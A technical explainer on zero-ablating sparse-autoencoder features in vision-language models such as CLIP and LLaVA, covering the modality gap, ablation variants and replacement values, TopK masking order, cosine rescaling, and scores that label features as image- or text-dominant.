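# Zero-ablating sparse features to test whether a vision-language model encodes a concept visually or textually

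## The question, the models and the sparse features

A vision-language model is a neural network that processes both images and text. Given a photograph of a woman, or the caption "a woman waiting for a bus", it computes a vector, which is a long list of numbers that it then uses to classify, match or describe the input. Interpretability researchers, who study how a trained network's internal numbers lead to its outputs, can split such a vector into a sum of simpler parts called features. Some features respond almost only to images and some almost only to text. If a model recognises "woman" in both photographs and captions, is that information carried by the features that respond to images, the features that respond to text, or both?

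Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, studied this question in CLIP, a widely used vision-language model. They set one group of features to zero (zero-ablation) and measured how much worse gender classification became. Classifying women depended more on the features that respond to images, and classifying men on those that respond to text. How to interpret these drops in performance depends on what a feature is and on what "visual" means, a word that papers in this area use in at least three ways.

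### Two encoders, one space

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), is a dual encoder. One network turns an image into a vector, and a separate network turns a text into a vector with the same number of entries (1,024 in the version that Yan and colleagues studied). These vectors are called embeddings. Because they have the same number of entries, any image can be compared with any text by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. CLIP scales every embedding to length 1, so the cosine is just the dot product.

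Training uses batches of $N$ image–caption pairs. For each image, the model has to pick out its own caption from the $N$ captions in the batch, and for each caption its own image. With $x_i$ for the embedding of image $i$ and $y_i$ for the embedding of its caption, the image-to-text half of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

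and the other half swaps the roles of images and texts. The number $\tau$, the temperature, ends up at 1/100 in CLIP, which means that an advantage of only 0.01 in cosine similarity multiplies a caption's odds by about 2.7. After training, one can classify a photograph without any further learning by embedding the phrases "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man" and taking whichever is closer. The field calls this zero-shot classification.

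The two sets of embeddings do not mix. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found that CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings lie in two completely separate regions of the shared space. They named this separation the modality gap, and they measure it by subtracting the average text embedding from the average image embedding:

$$\vec{\Delta}_{\text{gap}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i$$

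This vector has length 0.82 in CLIP, measured on 5,000 captioned photographs. For comparison, two single embeddings at right angles are about 1.41 apart.

Part of the gap exists before training starts. Liang and colleagues initialised the same network 25 times with random weights and fed every copy the same data, and each copy squeezed the data into its own narrow cone. Two encoders that start from different random weights therefore start apart, and the loss does little to bring them together. Add one fixed vector $c$ to every caption embedding in the formula above: each product $x_i\cdot y_j$ grows by $x_i\cdot c$, in the numerator and in every term of the denominator alike, so this half of the loss does not change at all. (The other half does change, and CLIP rescales its embeddings afterwards, so this is only part of an explanation.)

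The rest of the explanation for the gap is unsettled. The candidates in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) include the loss itself, mismatched pairs in the training data, too little training, and an information bias in the data. In July 2026, *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) said that a mechanistic understanding was still lacking. The shape of the gap is better known than its cause. In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) found that in CLIP and SigLIP, another family of dual encoders, a single direction accounted for 94.4 to 99.9% of the squared length of the difference between the average image and text embeddings. The gap's size varies from model to model. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026), it shrinks more or less steadily as either encoder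 grows, apart from a small rise at the largest text encoders.

Subtracting that single direction does not leave pure meaning. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) compared their own method with this kind of shift. After the shift, the image and text averages coincided, but the two clouds of points were still well apart. Each embedding evidently holds material specific to its modality that one constant offset does not capture, so researchers want a finer decomposition.

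### Models that generate text

LLaVA, which answers questions about images in sentences, combines a vision encoder with a language model. The vision encoder produces a vector for each small patch of the image. A projector, a small connecting network, converts these vectors into image tokens, which have the same format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes image and text tokens in one sequence, layer by layer, and writes its answer one token at a time.

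A generative vision-language model has a vector at every position and every layer, rather than one final image vector and one final text vector to compare. The information that a photograph shows a woman could be at an image token, at a word of the question, or at the position where the model is about to write "she". Changing a vector at an intermediate layer also changes the input to every later layer, whereas a change to CLIP's final embedding feeds directly into a similarity score or a classifier. This is one reason most of the direct evidence on zero-ablation comes from dual encoders such as CLIP.

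### Writing a vector as a sum of features

The individual coordinates of an embedding make poor units of analysis, because one coordinate often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the whole vector as a sum of learned directions, only a few of them active on any given input. The version in Yan and colleagues has two lines:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

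Here $x$ is the embedding and $b$ is the bias, a fixed vector that training learns and that serves as a common starting point for all inputs. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per feature, and multiplying by it gives each feature a score. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets all others to zero. What remains in $z$ are the coefficients. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has one column per feature, the feature's direction $d_j$, and so the second line amounts to

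$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j z_j\,d_j$$

The full set of directions is the dictionary.

An older variant uses ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, write its encoder as $z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$, with a separate bias for encoding. ReLU alone does not limit how many features are active, so training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, where the second term penalises the sum of the coefficients and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Yan and colleagues' code applies ReLU first and TopK afterwards, so their coefficients are never negative.

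Suppose, as a made-up example, that $x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.3)$ and $b = (0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$, so $x - b = (0.8, 0.4, 0.2)$. The dictionary has four features, each feature's encoder row equals its direction, and $k = 2$.

| Feature | Direction | Score | Coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | (−1, 0, 0) | −0.8 | 0 |

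The reconstruction is $(0.1, 0.1, 0.1) + 0.8\,(1,0,0) + 0.4\,(0,1,0) = (0.9, 0.5, 0.1)$. The first two numbers are right and the third is 0.2 too low, so the reconstruction error is $x - \hat{x} = (0, 0, 0.2)$, with squared length 0.04. With the same scores but ReLU in place of TopK, feature 3 would keep its 0.2 and the reconstruction would be exact, but three features would be active instead of two.

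Suppose the third number in the example is the one that distinguishes women from men. No experiment on the four coefficients could then reveal the distinction, because TopK has already discarded that number. The loss is considerable with real models too. It is usually measured with $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than the average embedding. Dhimoïla and colleagues trained dictionaries on six dual encoders, with about 20 active features per input, and reached $R^2$ values between 0.74 and 0.89, so the reconstructions missed 11% to 26% of the variation in the embeddings. They warn that their results hold for the reconstructions and not necessarily for the original embeddings. Yan and colleagues describe their reconstruction loss as very small.

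Their dictionary has 1,024 features, as many as the embedding has coordinates, with 32 active at a time. Dhimoïla and colleagues used eight features per coordinate. In both cases, a single sparse autoencoder processes photographs and captions with the same matrices and bias. The modalities can be compared because feature 17 on a photograph is then the same direction in space as feature 17 on a caption. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained dictionaries on four vision-language models. In all four, almost all of the coefficient weight belonged to features that were active nearly exclusively on images or nearly exclusively on text, rather than to shared features such as a single "woman" feature active on both.

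### Three meanings of "visual representation"

In the broadest sense, a visual representation is any vector a model computes from an image. Every coefficient of a photograph's embedding is then visual, and the concept "woman" is visually encoded if a classifier can recover it from that embedding.

In papers on sparse features, encoding a concept "visually" often has a narrower meaning, that a feature for the concept is active mainly on images. Such a feature is usually called image-dominant, while a text-dominant feature is active mainly on text and a cross-modal feature is active on both. Researchers assign these labels by applying a cut-off to a score. An image's embedding can encode a concept without an image-dominant feature for it. For example, a photograph's embedding may encode "woman" only through a cross-modal feature that is just as active on captions.

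Even a correct label describes when a feature is active, which may differ from what the feature represents. Dhimoïla and colleagues use separate terms for the two: a feature is unimodal or bimodal according to where it is active, and modality-specific or cross-modal according to the information it carries. (Elsewhere in this literature, and below, "cross-modal feature" refers to activity.) Papadimitriou and colleagues show how the mismatch can arise. A direction might represent "giraffe" and be almost unrelated to the difference between images and text, but lean very slightly towards text. Its scores on giraffe photographs would be nearly as high as on giraffe captions. But because TopK keeps only the highest scores, the feature may be active on captions and never on photographs. It would then look like a text feature even though many image embeddings point along it.

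In generative models, "visual" can also refer to activations at image-token positions. This meaning too can conflict with the broad sense, as an experiment on LLaVA by Olson and colleagues illustrates. They asked the model to define a concept ("What is a clock?") without a picture and recorded which features were active. Then they gave it a picture from the same class, asked for a description, and recorded the features active during its response. The two sets overlapped for nearly every class they examined. The second set is visual in the broad sense because it depends on an image, but it comes from positions where the model was writing words, so some of the overlap may come from the words of the description and not from the picture. Olson and colleagues present the finding as qualitative and preliminary.

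For "woman" in CLIP, only the senses based on the embedding and the feature labels apply, because the final embedding has no token positions. In LLaVA all three senses apply, and an experiment can give a different answer for each.

### The test in four steps

1. Label the features. Run many image–caption pairs through the model and the sparse autoencoder, compute for each feature how much of its activity comes from images, and sort the features into image-dominant, text-dominant and cross-modal groups.
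2. Set one group to zero. If $S$ is the group, the altered vector is $\tilde{x}_S = b + \sum_{j\notin S} z_j\,d_j$, the same sum as before without the features in $S$. (Zero is one choice of replacement value among several.)
3. Read out the concept. Something has to turn the altered vector into a measured result. This readout can be a classifier, a similarity score or, in a generative model, the remaining layers and the answer they produce.
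4. Compare the losses. Writing $A$ for accuracy, the loss from removing group $S$ is $L_S = A(\hat{x}) - A(\tilde{x}_S)$. If removing the image-dominant features costs much more than removing the text-dominant ones, the researcher infers that the concept is mainly visual, in the sense of image-dominant features.

The outcome depends heavily on the third step. Dhimoïla and colleagues also zeroed features, in dictionaries trained with a mild penalty to encourage shared features. When they removed every feature active only on images or only on text, the ability to match images with captions hardly changed in most of their six models. This can be reconciled with the gender result, in which one-modality features mattered a good deal. Matching a picture to its caption requires only what the two have in common, while a gender readout on photographs can draw on anything in the photograph's embedding,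 including details of clothing or hair that captions rarely mention.

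## What setting a feature to zero does

"Setting a feature to zero" can mean at least three different edits. All three start from the same coefficients but give the readout different inputs, so a feature can look important under one edit and irrelevant under another.

### Three versions of the edit

An embedding $x$ has the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, with coefficients $z_j$, directions $d_j$ and bias $b$. The reconstruction error is $e = x - \hat{x}$, and $S$ is the group of features to remove.

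Version (a) never goes back to the embedding. The researcher sets the chosen coefficients to zero and gives the list of coefficients, which the field calls the code, straight to a classifier:

$$\tilde{z}_j = 0 \ \text{ if } j \in S, \qquad \tilde{z}_j = z_j \ \text{ otherwise}$$

The classifier's only input is the remaining coefficients. It does not use the bias, the error or the feature directions, so it treats two features that point almost the same way as unrelated columns of numbers. Yan and colleagues used this kind of readout to check their modality labels, but on CLIP's own coordinates instead of sparse features. They took embeddings of images and texts from COCO (everyday photographs with captions), set chosen coordinates to zero, and used the rest as the input to a logistic regression.

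Version (b), the one in the four-step test above, sets the coefficients to zero and then decodes:

$$\tilde{x}^{(b)} = b + \sum_{j \notin S} z_j\, d_j$$

The result is a vector in the original space, so one can compare it with a text embedding or pass it to a later layer. It no longer contains the features in $S$ or the error $e$.

Version (c) subtracts the features' contribution from the original vector and touches nothing else:

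$$\tilde{x}^{(c)} = x - \sum_{j \in S} z_j\, d_j = \tilde{x}^{(b)} + e$$

In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) edited two vision encoders this way, DINOv2 and SigLIP's image encoder. Li subtracted one feature's contribution from every image patch's vector at one layer, which leaves the error term in place, then ran the later layers on the result and recorded how the final output changed. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) also keep the error term in every edit, but in language models.

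The made-up embedding from before shows the difference. It was $x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.3)$, with bias $(0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$, coefficients $(0.8, 0.4, 0, 0)$ and error $(0, 0, 0.2)$. Removing feature 1 gives:

| Version | Result | What is left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) read the code | (0, 0.4, 0, 0) | the other coefficients |
| (b) decode | (0.1, 0.5, 0.1) | the bias and the other features |
| (c) subtract | (0.1, 0.5, 0.3) | the bias, the other features and the error |

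Suppose again that the third number distinguishes women from men. A classifier can still find it under version (c) but not under (a) or (b), where it was already missing before anyone removed feature 1.

For this reason each version needs its own baseline. Version (a) should start from the accuracy on the full code, version (b) from the accuracy on $\hat{x}$, and version (c) from the accuracy on $x$. A researcher who compares version (b) with the original embedding measures two losses at once:

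$$A(x) - A(\tilde{x}^{(b)}) = \big[A(x) - A(\hat{x})\big] + \big[A(\hat{x}) - A(\tilde{x}^{(b)})\big]$$

The first bracket is the change caused by replacing the original vector with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and it is the same whatever is in $S$. Researchers who study language models routinely report a related measure. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) describes the usual score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the model's behavior with the reconstruction gets closer to its original behavior. The change may not be small. Li's autoencoders left about 10% of the variance unexplained at two of the layers he edited, and the dual-encoder dictionaries of Dhimoïla and colleagues left more.

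Version (c) stays closest to the model as it normally runs, so it is the natural choice for testing what the model uses. But it keeps the error $e$, which no feature describes, so if accuracy hardly falls, the concept may be in either $e$ or the features outside $S$. Version (b) rules out $e$ by discarding it, but its results then support a claim only about the dictionary's reconstruction of the embedding.

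The size of the edit does not determine the size of the effect in any of the versions. If the readout is a linear classifier with weights $w$, subtracting feature $j$ changes its score by exactly $-z_j\,(w \cdot d_j)$, so removing a feature whose direction is orthogonal to $w$ changes nothing, however large its coefficient. If there are later layers, the same holds approximately, with the gradient of the output in place of $w$. Guo and colleagues give an example from the language model Gemma-2-9B, which assigned probability 0.349 to "Turkish" as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the feature that ranked first by a statistical importance score barely moved that probability. Zeroing the feature that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large. They picked the example after the main analysis, but the aggregate result agrees with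 it. Among single features whose removal had any effect, the gradient predicted the sign of the change in 91 to 97% of cases. A linear probe, which predicts the effect from how the feature and the output vary together across prompts, was correct in 17 to 35%.

### When zero is an ordinary value

In the autoencoder of Yan and colleagues, 32 of 1,024 features are active on any input, so the average feature is off 97% of the time. Li's dictionaries have 6,144 features at two of the layers he edited. On the average image patch 223 of them are active in SigLIP's layer 11 and 552 in DINOv2's layer 6, which leaves the average feature off on 96% and 91% of patches. For such a feature zero is the most common value. Setting it to zero on a photograph where it was active gives the coefficient it would have had on most other photographs, and "the feature is absent" is a fair description of the result.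 (A negative coefficient would be another matter, since no input produces one.)

If a feature is active on nearly every photograph, setting it to zero on a photograph produces an unusual vector. Researchers usually count activity over the whole dataset, which can hide this problem when the data mix images and captions. For example, in a dataset with equal numbers of photographs and captions, a feature that is active on every photograph and no caption is off half the time, which looks unremarkable. But zeroing it on a photograph removes something all photographs share, making the vector resemble a caption's in that respect. Removing a whole group of image-dominant features may do this many times in one edit.

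The problem arises more generally with dense units, such as the raw coordinates of a CLIP embedding, which are almost never exactly zero. If a coordinate's values scatter evenly on both sides of zero, then zero is a typical value and the edit is mild. If they cluster around 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.05, zero is eight standard deviations below the mean. Sparse coefficients differ from raw coordinates because they have a built-in off state at zero.

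*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) shows how misleading zero-ablation can be when zero is an abnormal value for the vectors being replaced. Some vision models process a few extra vectors, called registers, alongside the vectors for the image patches. Registers correspond to no place in the image, and the model uses them as working space. Setting the registers of DINOv3 to zero after every block of the network reduced a classifier's accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet categories from 62.0% to 25.4%, and a score for labelling the objects in a scene from 78.5% to 47.6%. Those drops alone would suggest that the registers hold information about the image that the model needs.

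They then replaced the registers with their average over 5,000 images, with random noise of the same mean and variance, or with registers from a different image. Classification accuracy stayed between 62.0% and 62.1% each time. The model evidently needs something register-like in those positions, but for these tasks it hardly matters which image it came from. Zeroing disturbed the rest of the network much more than the other replacements did. After zeroing, the patch vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.58 to their original values, compared with at least 0.998 after the other replacements.

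The same paper also shows that the gentler replacements can detect when a vector's content matters. Replacing the vector that summarises the whole image, which the classifier reads, with its average cut accuracy to 0.1%. That is chance for 1,000 categories, and zeroing the vector gave the same result. However, registers are dense vectors, so the experiment does not show that zeroing a sparse feature that is usually off does comparable harm.

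### Other replacement values

Zero is one of several values that can replace the coefficient $z_j$. In version (c), replacing $z_j$ with a value $a$ gives $x + (a - z_j)\,d_j$, and the methods differ only in the choice of $a$.

| Method | Replacement for $z_j$ | Removes | Keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 | the average level and all variation | nothing of the feature |
| Mean | its average over a reference set | variation between inputs | the average level |
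| Resample | its value on another input, chosen at random | the link to this input | the range of values that occur |
| Substituted noise | a random draw with matching mean and variance | the link to this input | the mean and the spread |
| Added noise | its own value plus a random number | part of the signal | the rest of the signal |
| Optimal | the constant that does the least damage | variation between inputs | whatever constant level suits the readout best |

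*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) studies attention heads in reasoning models. Attention heads are the units of a language model that move information from one word to another. The paper splits each activation into a reference mean and a deviation from that mean. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, while zeroing removes both parts and so counts the mean as part of what the component contributes.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared resampling with zeroing on a tiny network whose algorithm they knew because it was compiled rather than trained. At each position in a string, the network outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". Its only working attention head receives data over two connections, one directly from the input string and one through an earlier processing block. The head uses the direct connection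 only to get the position of each character. Positions are the same for every string of a given length, so resampling that connection, which replaces its values with those from another string of the same length, doesn't change the output and marks the connection as unnecessary. Zeroing removes the position information and breaks the network, which marks the same connection as essential. Miller and colleagues also tested three automatic methods for finding the necessary connections, and all three recovered them perfectly once the definition of "necessary" used the same replacement as the search.

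For the gender question, mean ablation over a balanced set of photographs of men and women preserves what the photographs have in common, such as the presence of a person, and removes what distinguishes the two groups, which is probably what a researcher asking about gender wants. Averaging over all of COCO, which also includes photographs of trains and giraffes, would remove part of "person" as well. Mean ablation therefore requires choosing a reference set, and that choice partly determines what the experiment tests. Zeroing avoids the choice, but it mixes the effect of losing "woman" with the effect of losing whatever the feature adds to every photograph.

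Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which a replacement can hurt. It deletes information about the input, which is the effect that an ablation is supposed to measure. It can also insert false information, so that the network treats the input as a different one, or as something unlike anything in its training. They call this second effect spoofing. Their remedy is to search for the constant $a^*$ that brings the output of the edited model, $M(x, a)$, closest to that of the intact model, $M(x)$:

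$$a^* = \arg\min_a \ \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x, a),\, M(x)\big)$$

No replacement that is independent of the input does less damage on average than $a^*$, the constant with the lowest expected loss. The expected loss of a random replacement is the average of the losses of the constants it can take, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it. Since $a^*$ also carries no information about the particular input, it removes as much information as zero or the mean does. Li and Janson attribute any further damage from zero or mean ablation to spoofing.

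The further damage was large. They tested components of GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zeroing, 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation and 17.7% of the loss from resampling. They also ranked the components by importance under each method and compared each ranking with one from a more careful edit, which replaces a component's value with its value on the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.590 for zeroing, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.907 for optimal ablation.

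Unlike the other methods in this scheme, adding noise leaves the original value in place under the noise, so Li and Janson class it as a partial ablation. Parodi and colleagues instead replaced the registers entirely with noise. Optimal ablation requires training the constant for every component and every task, and the constant may be a value that the component never takes.

For a linear readout on CLIP's final embedding, the ablation methods can be compared without an experiment. Replacing a feature's coefficient $z$ with $a$ changes the readout's score by $(a - z)(w \cdot d)$, so the average squared change is $(w \cdot d)^2\,\mathbb{E}[(a-z)^2]$. Mean ablation minimizes this by setting $a$ to the mean of $z$. As a simplified example, suppose a feature has coefficient 1 on a fraction $p$ of the inputs and 0 on the rest. The average squared change, in units of $(w \cdot d)^2$, is then $p$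 for zeroing, $p(1-p)$ for mean ablation and $2p(1-p)$ for resampling.

| Active on | Zero | Mean | Resample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% of inputs | 0.030 | 0.029 | 0.058 |
| 50% of inputs | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 99% of inputs | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.020 |

For a rarely active feature, setting the activation to zero is practically the same as setting it to its mean, and both change it less than resampling does. For a feature that is active 99% of the time, the expected squared change from zeroing is a hundred times that from using the mean, and nearly all of it comes from removing a constant that is the same for every input.

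The constant matters only if the researcher keeps the original classifier. If the researcher trains a new linear classifier on the altered vectors, its intercept absorbs any constant shift, so zero, mean and optimal ablation should all give about the same accuracy.

### What changes when researchers switch methods

Some evidence favors ablating to zero. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) removed growing numbers of feature maps, the grids of responses that each filter produces across an image, from convolutional networks that classify small photographs. Setting the maps to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean, so they used zero in all their experiments. A plausible reason is that these networks apply ReLU after almost every layer, which makes zero a common value, while the mean may be a value that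 the unit rarely takes. Sparse autoencoder features are also usually zero. Mean ablation of a few hundred rare features would leave all of them faintly active at once, in a dictionary where normally 32 are active. The calculation for linear readouts does not cover this case, because it assumes that nothing downstream reacts to an unusual combination of features.

Later comparisons mostly find that the size of an effect depends on the ablation method, while its rough pattern often survives. *Thinking Sparks!* deliberately kept zero ablation after preliminary runs in which practical variants of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of attention heads from another. It presents zeroing as an aggressive test of switching a group off completely, not as the uniquely correct operation. *Beyond Importance* (2026) compared deletion methods on factual recall in GPT-2 small. Zeroing, mean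 ablation and swapping in values from another input all ranked the same group of components first out of 24. The contrast under study had the same sign under zero and mean ablation, but its magnitude differed. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) zeroed the components that mattered most for each of six tasks in five language models. Removing one task's attention heads and processing blocks hurt the other tasks about as much as it hurt the task itself. Repeating the experiments with mean ablation led to the same conclusions.

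However, the ranking of methods can change with the replacement value. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) evaluates methods that predict which parts of a language model matter for its output. Its main test swaps in activations from a matched input. When activations were set to zero instead, the gradient-based methods that had been strong performed much worse, though the paper's own method did well in both settings. The replacement value also matters for the modality test, which compares two groups of features. If zero is an ordinary value for most text-dominant features but an abnormal one for many image-dominant features, part of the difference between their losses comes from the replacement value.

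Mean ablation can also do damage that has little to do with the content it removes. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, replaced the output of one block at a time in several image classifiers with its mean. For each block, they also made an edit of exactly the same size at the same place, but with its channels shuffled so that it no longer related to what the block had computed. In the smallest MambaVision model, the two edits did almost identical damage, with an average difference across blocks of between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points. In DeiT-Small, a standard vision transformer, the mean replacement did up to 4.2 points more damage than the shuffled edit.

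So the control can detect content where content matters, and most of the small drop in MambaVision came from disturbing a sensitive place in the network. The two models are not quite comparable, because removing a block lowers accuracy by only 0.11 to 0.34 points on average in MambaVision, where later blocks can make up for a missing one, against 1.7 in DeiT-Small. The same control is easy to apply to sparse features. One can subtract a random vector of the same length as the feature's contribution and check whether accuracy falls as much as it does when the feature is set to zero.

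### Masking before or after TopK

In an autoencoder with TopK the order of operations matters. Let $s = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)$ be the scores, and let $m$ be a mask with 0 for the features to remove and 1 for the others. A researcher can apply the mask to the finished coefficients or to the scores:

$$\text{after: } \ \tilde{z} = m \odot \text{TopK}(s), \qquad\qquad \text{before: } \ \tilde{z} = \text{TopK}(m \odot s)$$

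where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. In the made-up example the scores were $(0.8, 0.4, 0.2, -0.8)$ and $k$ was 2. Masking feature 1 after TopK leaves only feature 2, and the reconstruction is $(0.1, 0.5, 0.1)$. Masking it before TopK turns the scores into $(0, 0.4, 0.2, -0.8)$. The two highest are now those of features 2 and 3, so feature 3 takes the free place and the reconstruction becomes $(0.1, 0.5, 0.3)$.

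The third number, which stood for the difference between women and men, is back, though the intact reconstruction did not contain it. An experimenter who masks before TopK could therefore remove a feature, see gender accuracy rise, and conclude that the feature had been interfering. But accuracy would have risen because a previously discarded feature replaced the removed one.

Removing a large group of features before TopK can let many features from outside the group into the 32 places. If the group is the image-dominant features, those that enter on a photograph must be text-dominant or cross-modal. The giraffe direction of Papadimitriou and colleagues narrowly misses the TopK cut on photographs, so it may become active when the features that outscore it are removed. The measured loss for image-dominant features would then be too small, because text-dominant features would partly replace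 them.

Masking after TopK does not cause refill. Neither does masking in a ReLU autoencoder like Li's, where each coefficient depends only on the feature's own encoder row and bias. Refill can also happen when someone subtracts a feature from the embedding and runs the result through the same TopK autoencoder again, because another feature can take the freed place. Nobody appears to have measured how much refill changes a modality result in a real dictionary, so a paper that uses TopK should state where it applied the mask.

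### Cosine similarity rescales what remains

The other side effect comes from the readout. Cosine similarity divides by the length of the vector, so removing one feature changes the weight of all the rest. For example, an embedding with two features at right angles and coefficients $(3, 4)$ has length $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$, and its cosine similarity to the second axis is $4/5 = 0.8$. Zeroing the first coefficient gives $(0, 4)$, which has length 4, so the similarity rises to $4/4 = 1.0$ even though the second coefficient hasn't changed. The dot product with the second axis stays at 4 because it doesn't divide by the length.

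In general, for a caption embedding $t$ of length 1, removing feature $j$ by subtraction gives

$$\cos(\tilde{x}, t) = \frac{x \cdot t - z_j\,(d_j \cdot t)}{\lVert x - z_j d_j \rVert}$$

The numerator measures how much the feature contributed to the match with this caption, while the denominator depends on the length of the edited vector, which is the same for every caption.

Whether the denominator matters depends on what the researcher compares. In zero-shot classification, one image is compared with several captions, and the denominator is the same for all of them, so it can change how strongly the model favours the winning caption but not which caption wins. Suppose an image has similarities 0.24 and 0.20 to "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man", and a researcher removes a feature that is at right angles to both captions, which shortens the image vector by a fifth. The similarities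 rise to 0.30 and 0.25. At CLIP's temperature, the odds in favour of "woman" rise from about 55 to 1 to about 148 to 1, even though the image's dot product with each caption is unchanged.

When a caption is used to retrieve its image from many, zeroing a feature can change the ranking because cosine similarity divides by each image's norm. Suppose image A has coefficients $(3, 4, 0)$, image B has $(0, 4, 2)$, and the caption points along the second axis. Before the edit, the similarities are 0.80 for A and about 0.89 for B, so B ranks first. Zeroing the first feature raises A to 1.0 and leaves B unchanged, so A ranks first even though both images' coefficients on the caption's axis are still 4.

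A logistic regression on the code, as in version (a), does not divide by the code's length unless someone normalises the code first. For a readout that uses cosines, the simplest check is to also compute the dot product with the original length. If the cosine rises but the dot product does not change, the removed feature was only adding to the length.

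## Which features count as visual and which as textual

Every version of the ablation removes a set of features chosen by the share of each feature's activity that comes from images. Researchers compute this share in different ways, and the method can determine whether a feature counts as visual or textual.

### Two scores

Yan and colleagues compute the share within each image–caption pair and then average over the pairs. They call the result the Modality Dominance Score. If feature $j$ has coefficient $z^{\text{img}}_{ij}$ on image $i$ and $z^{\text{txt}}_{ij}$ on its caption, the score over $M$ pairs is

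$$R_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{|z^{\text{img}}_{ij}|}{|z^{\text{img}}_{ij}|+|z^{\text{txt}}_{ij}|}$$

The absolute values matter because they also apply the score to CLIP's raw coordinates, which can be negative. Papadimitriou and colleagues average first and divide afterwards. Their modality score is

$$m_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z^{\text{img}}_j]}{\mathbb{E}[z^{\text{img}}_j]+\mathbb{E}[z^{\text{txt}}_j]}$$

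On both scales, a feature scores 1 if it is active only on images and 0 if it is active only on text. Dhimoïla and colleagues use the second formula with squared coefficients, replacing $\mathbb{E}[z_j]$ with $\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]$.

Suppose a feature has these coefficients on four pairs, with the image first: (10, 1), (0, 1), (0, 1), (0, 1).

| Score | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modality Dominance Score | (10/11 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 | 0.23 |
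| Modality score | 2.5 / (2.5 + 1) | 0.71 |
| Modality score on squared coefficients | 25 / (25 + 1) | 0.96 |

The feature leans towards text on the Modality Dominance Score and towards images on the other two scores, because the scores weight the pairs differently. The feature is active only on the caption in three of the four pairs, but one photograph supplies most of its total activation. The Modality Dominance Score gives every pair the same influence, however strongly the feature responds. The modality score gives strong responses more influence, and squaring the activations gives them more still.

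If the feature's direction has length 1, setting its coefficient to zero removes a vector of length $|z_j|$, so $\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]$ is the average squared length of the removed vector. A score of 0.96 on the squared version means that 96% of the squared length removed comes from photographs.

None of the scores can detect a feature that responds to unrelated things in the two modalities. For example, a feature that is active equally often and equally strongly on photographs of dogs and on captions about trains would get 0.5 on every score, although it has no meaning common to both.

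### When a feature is off on both sides

The Modality Dominance Score handles sparse features poorly because an image-caption pair contributes 0/0 when the feature is off on both. This rarely happens with CLIP's raw coordinates. But in the sparse autoencoder of Yan and colleagues, where 32 of 1,024 features are active per input, the average feature would be off on both in about 94% of pairs if its activity on images and captions were independent.

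When a feature is inactive on both the photograph and the caption in a pair, its ratio is 0/0. One can skip such pairs, count them as 0.5, or add a tiny number to the denominator, which makes the ratio 0. One can compare these rules on a photo-only feature that is active on 1% of the photographs, a caption-only feature that is active on 1% of the captions, and a shared feature that is equally active on both members of 1% of the pairs.

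| Rule for pairs with no activity | Photo-only | Caption-only | Shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skip the pair | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Count it as 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Add a tiny number to the denominator | 0.01 | 0 | 0.005 |

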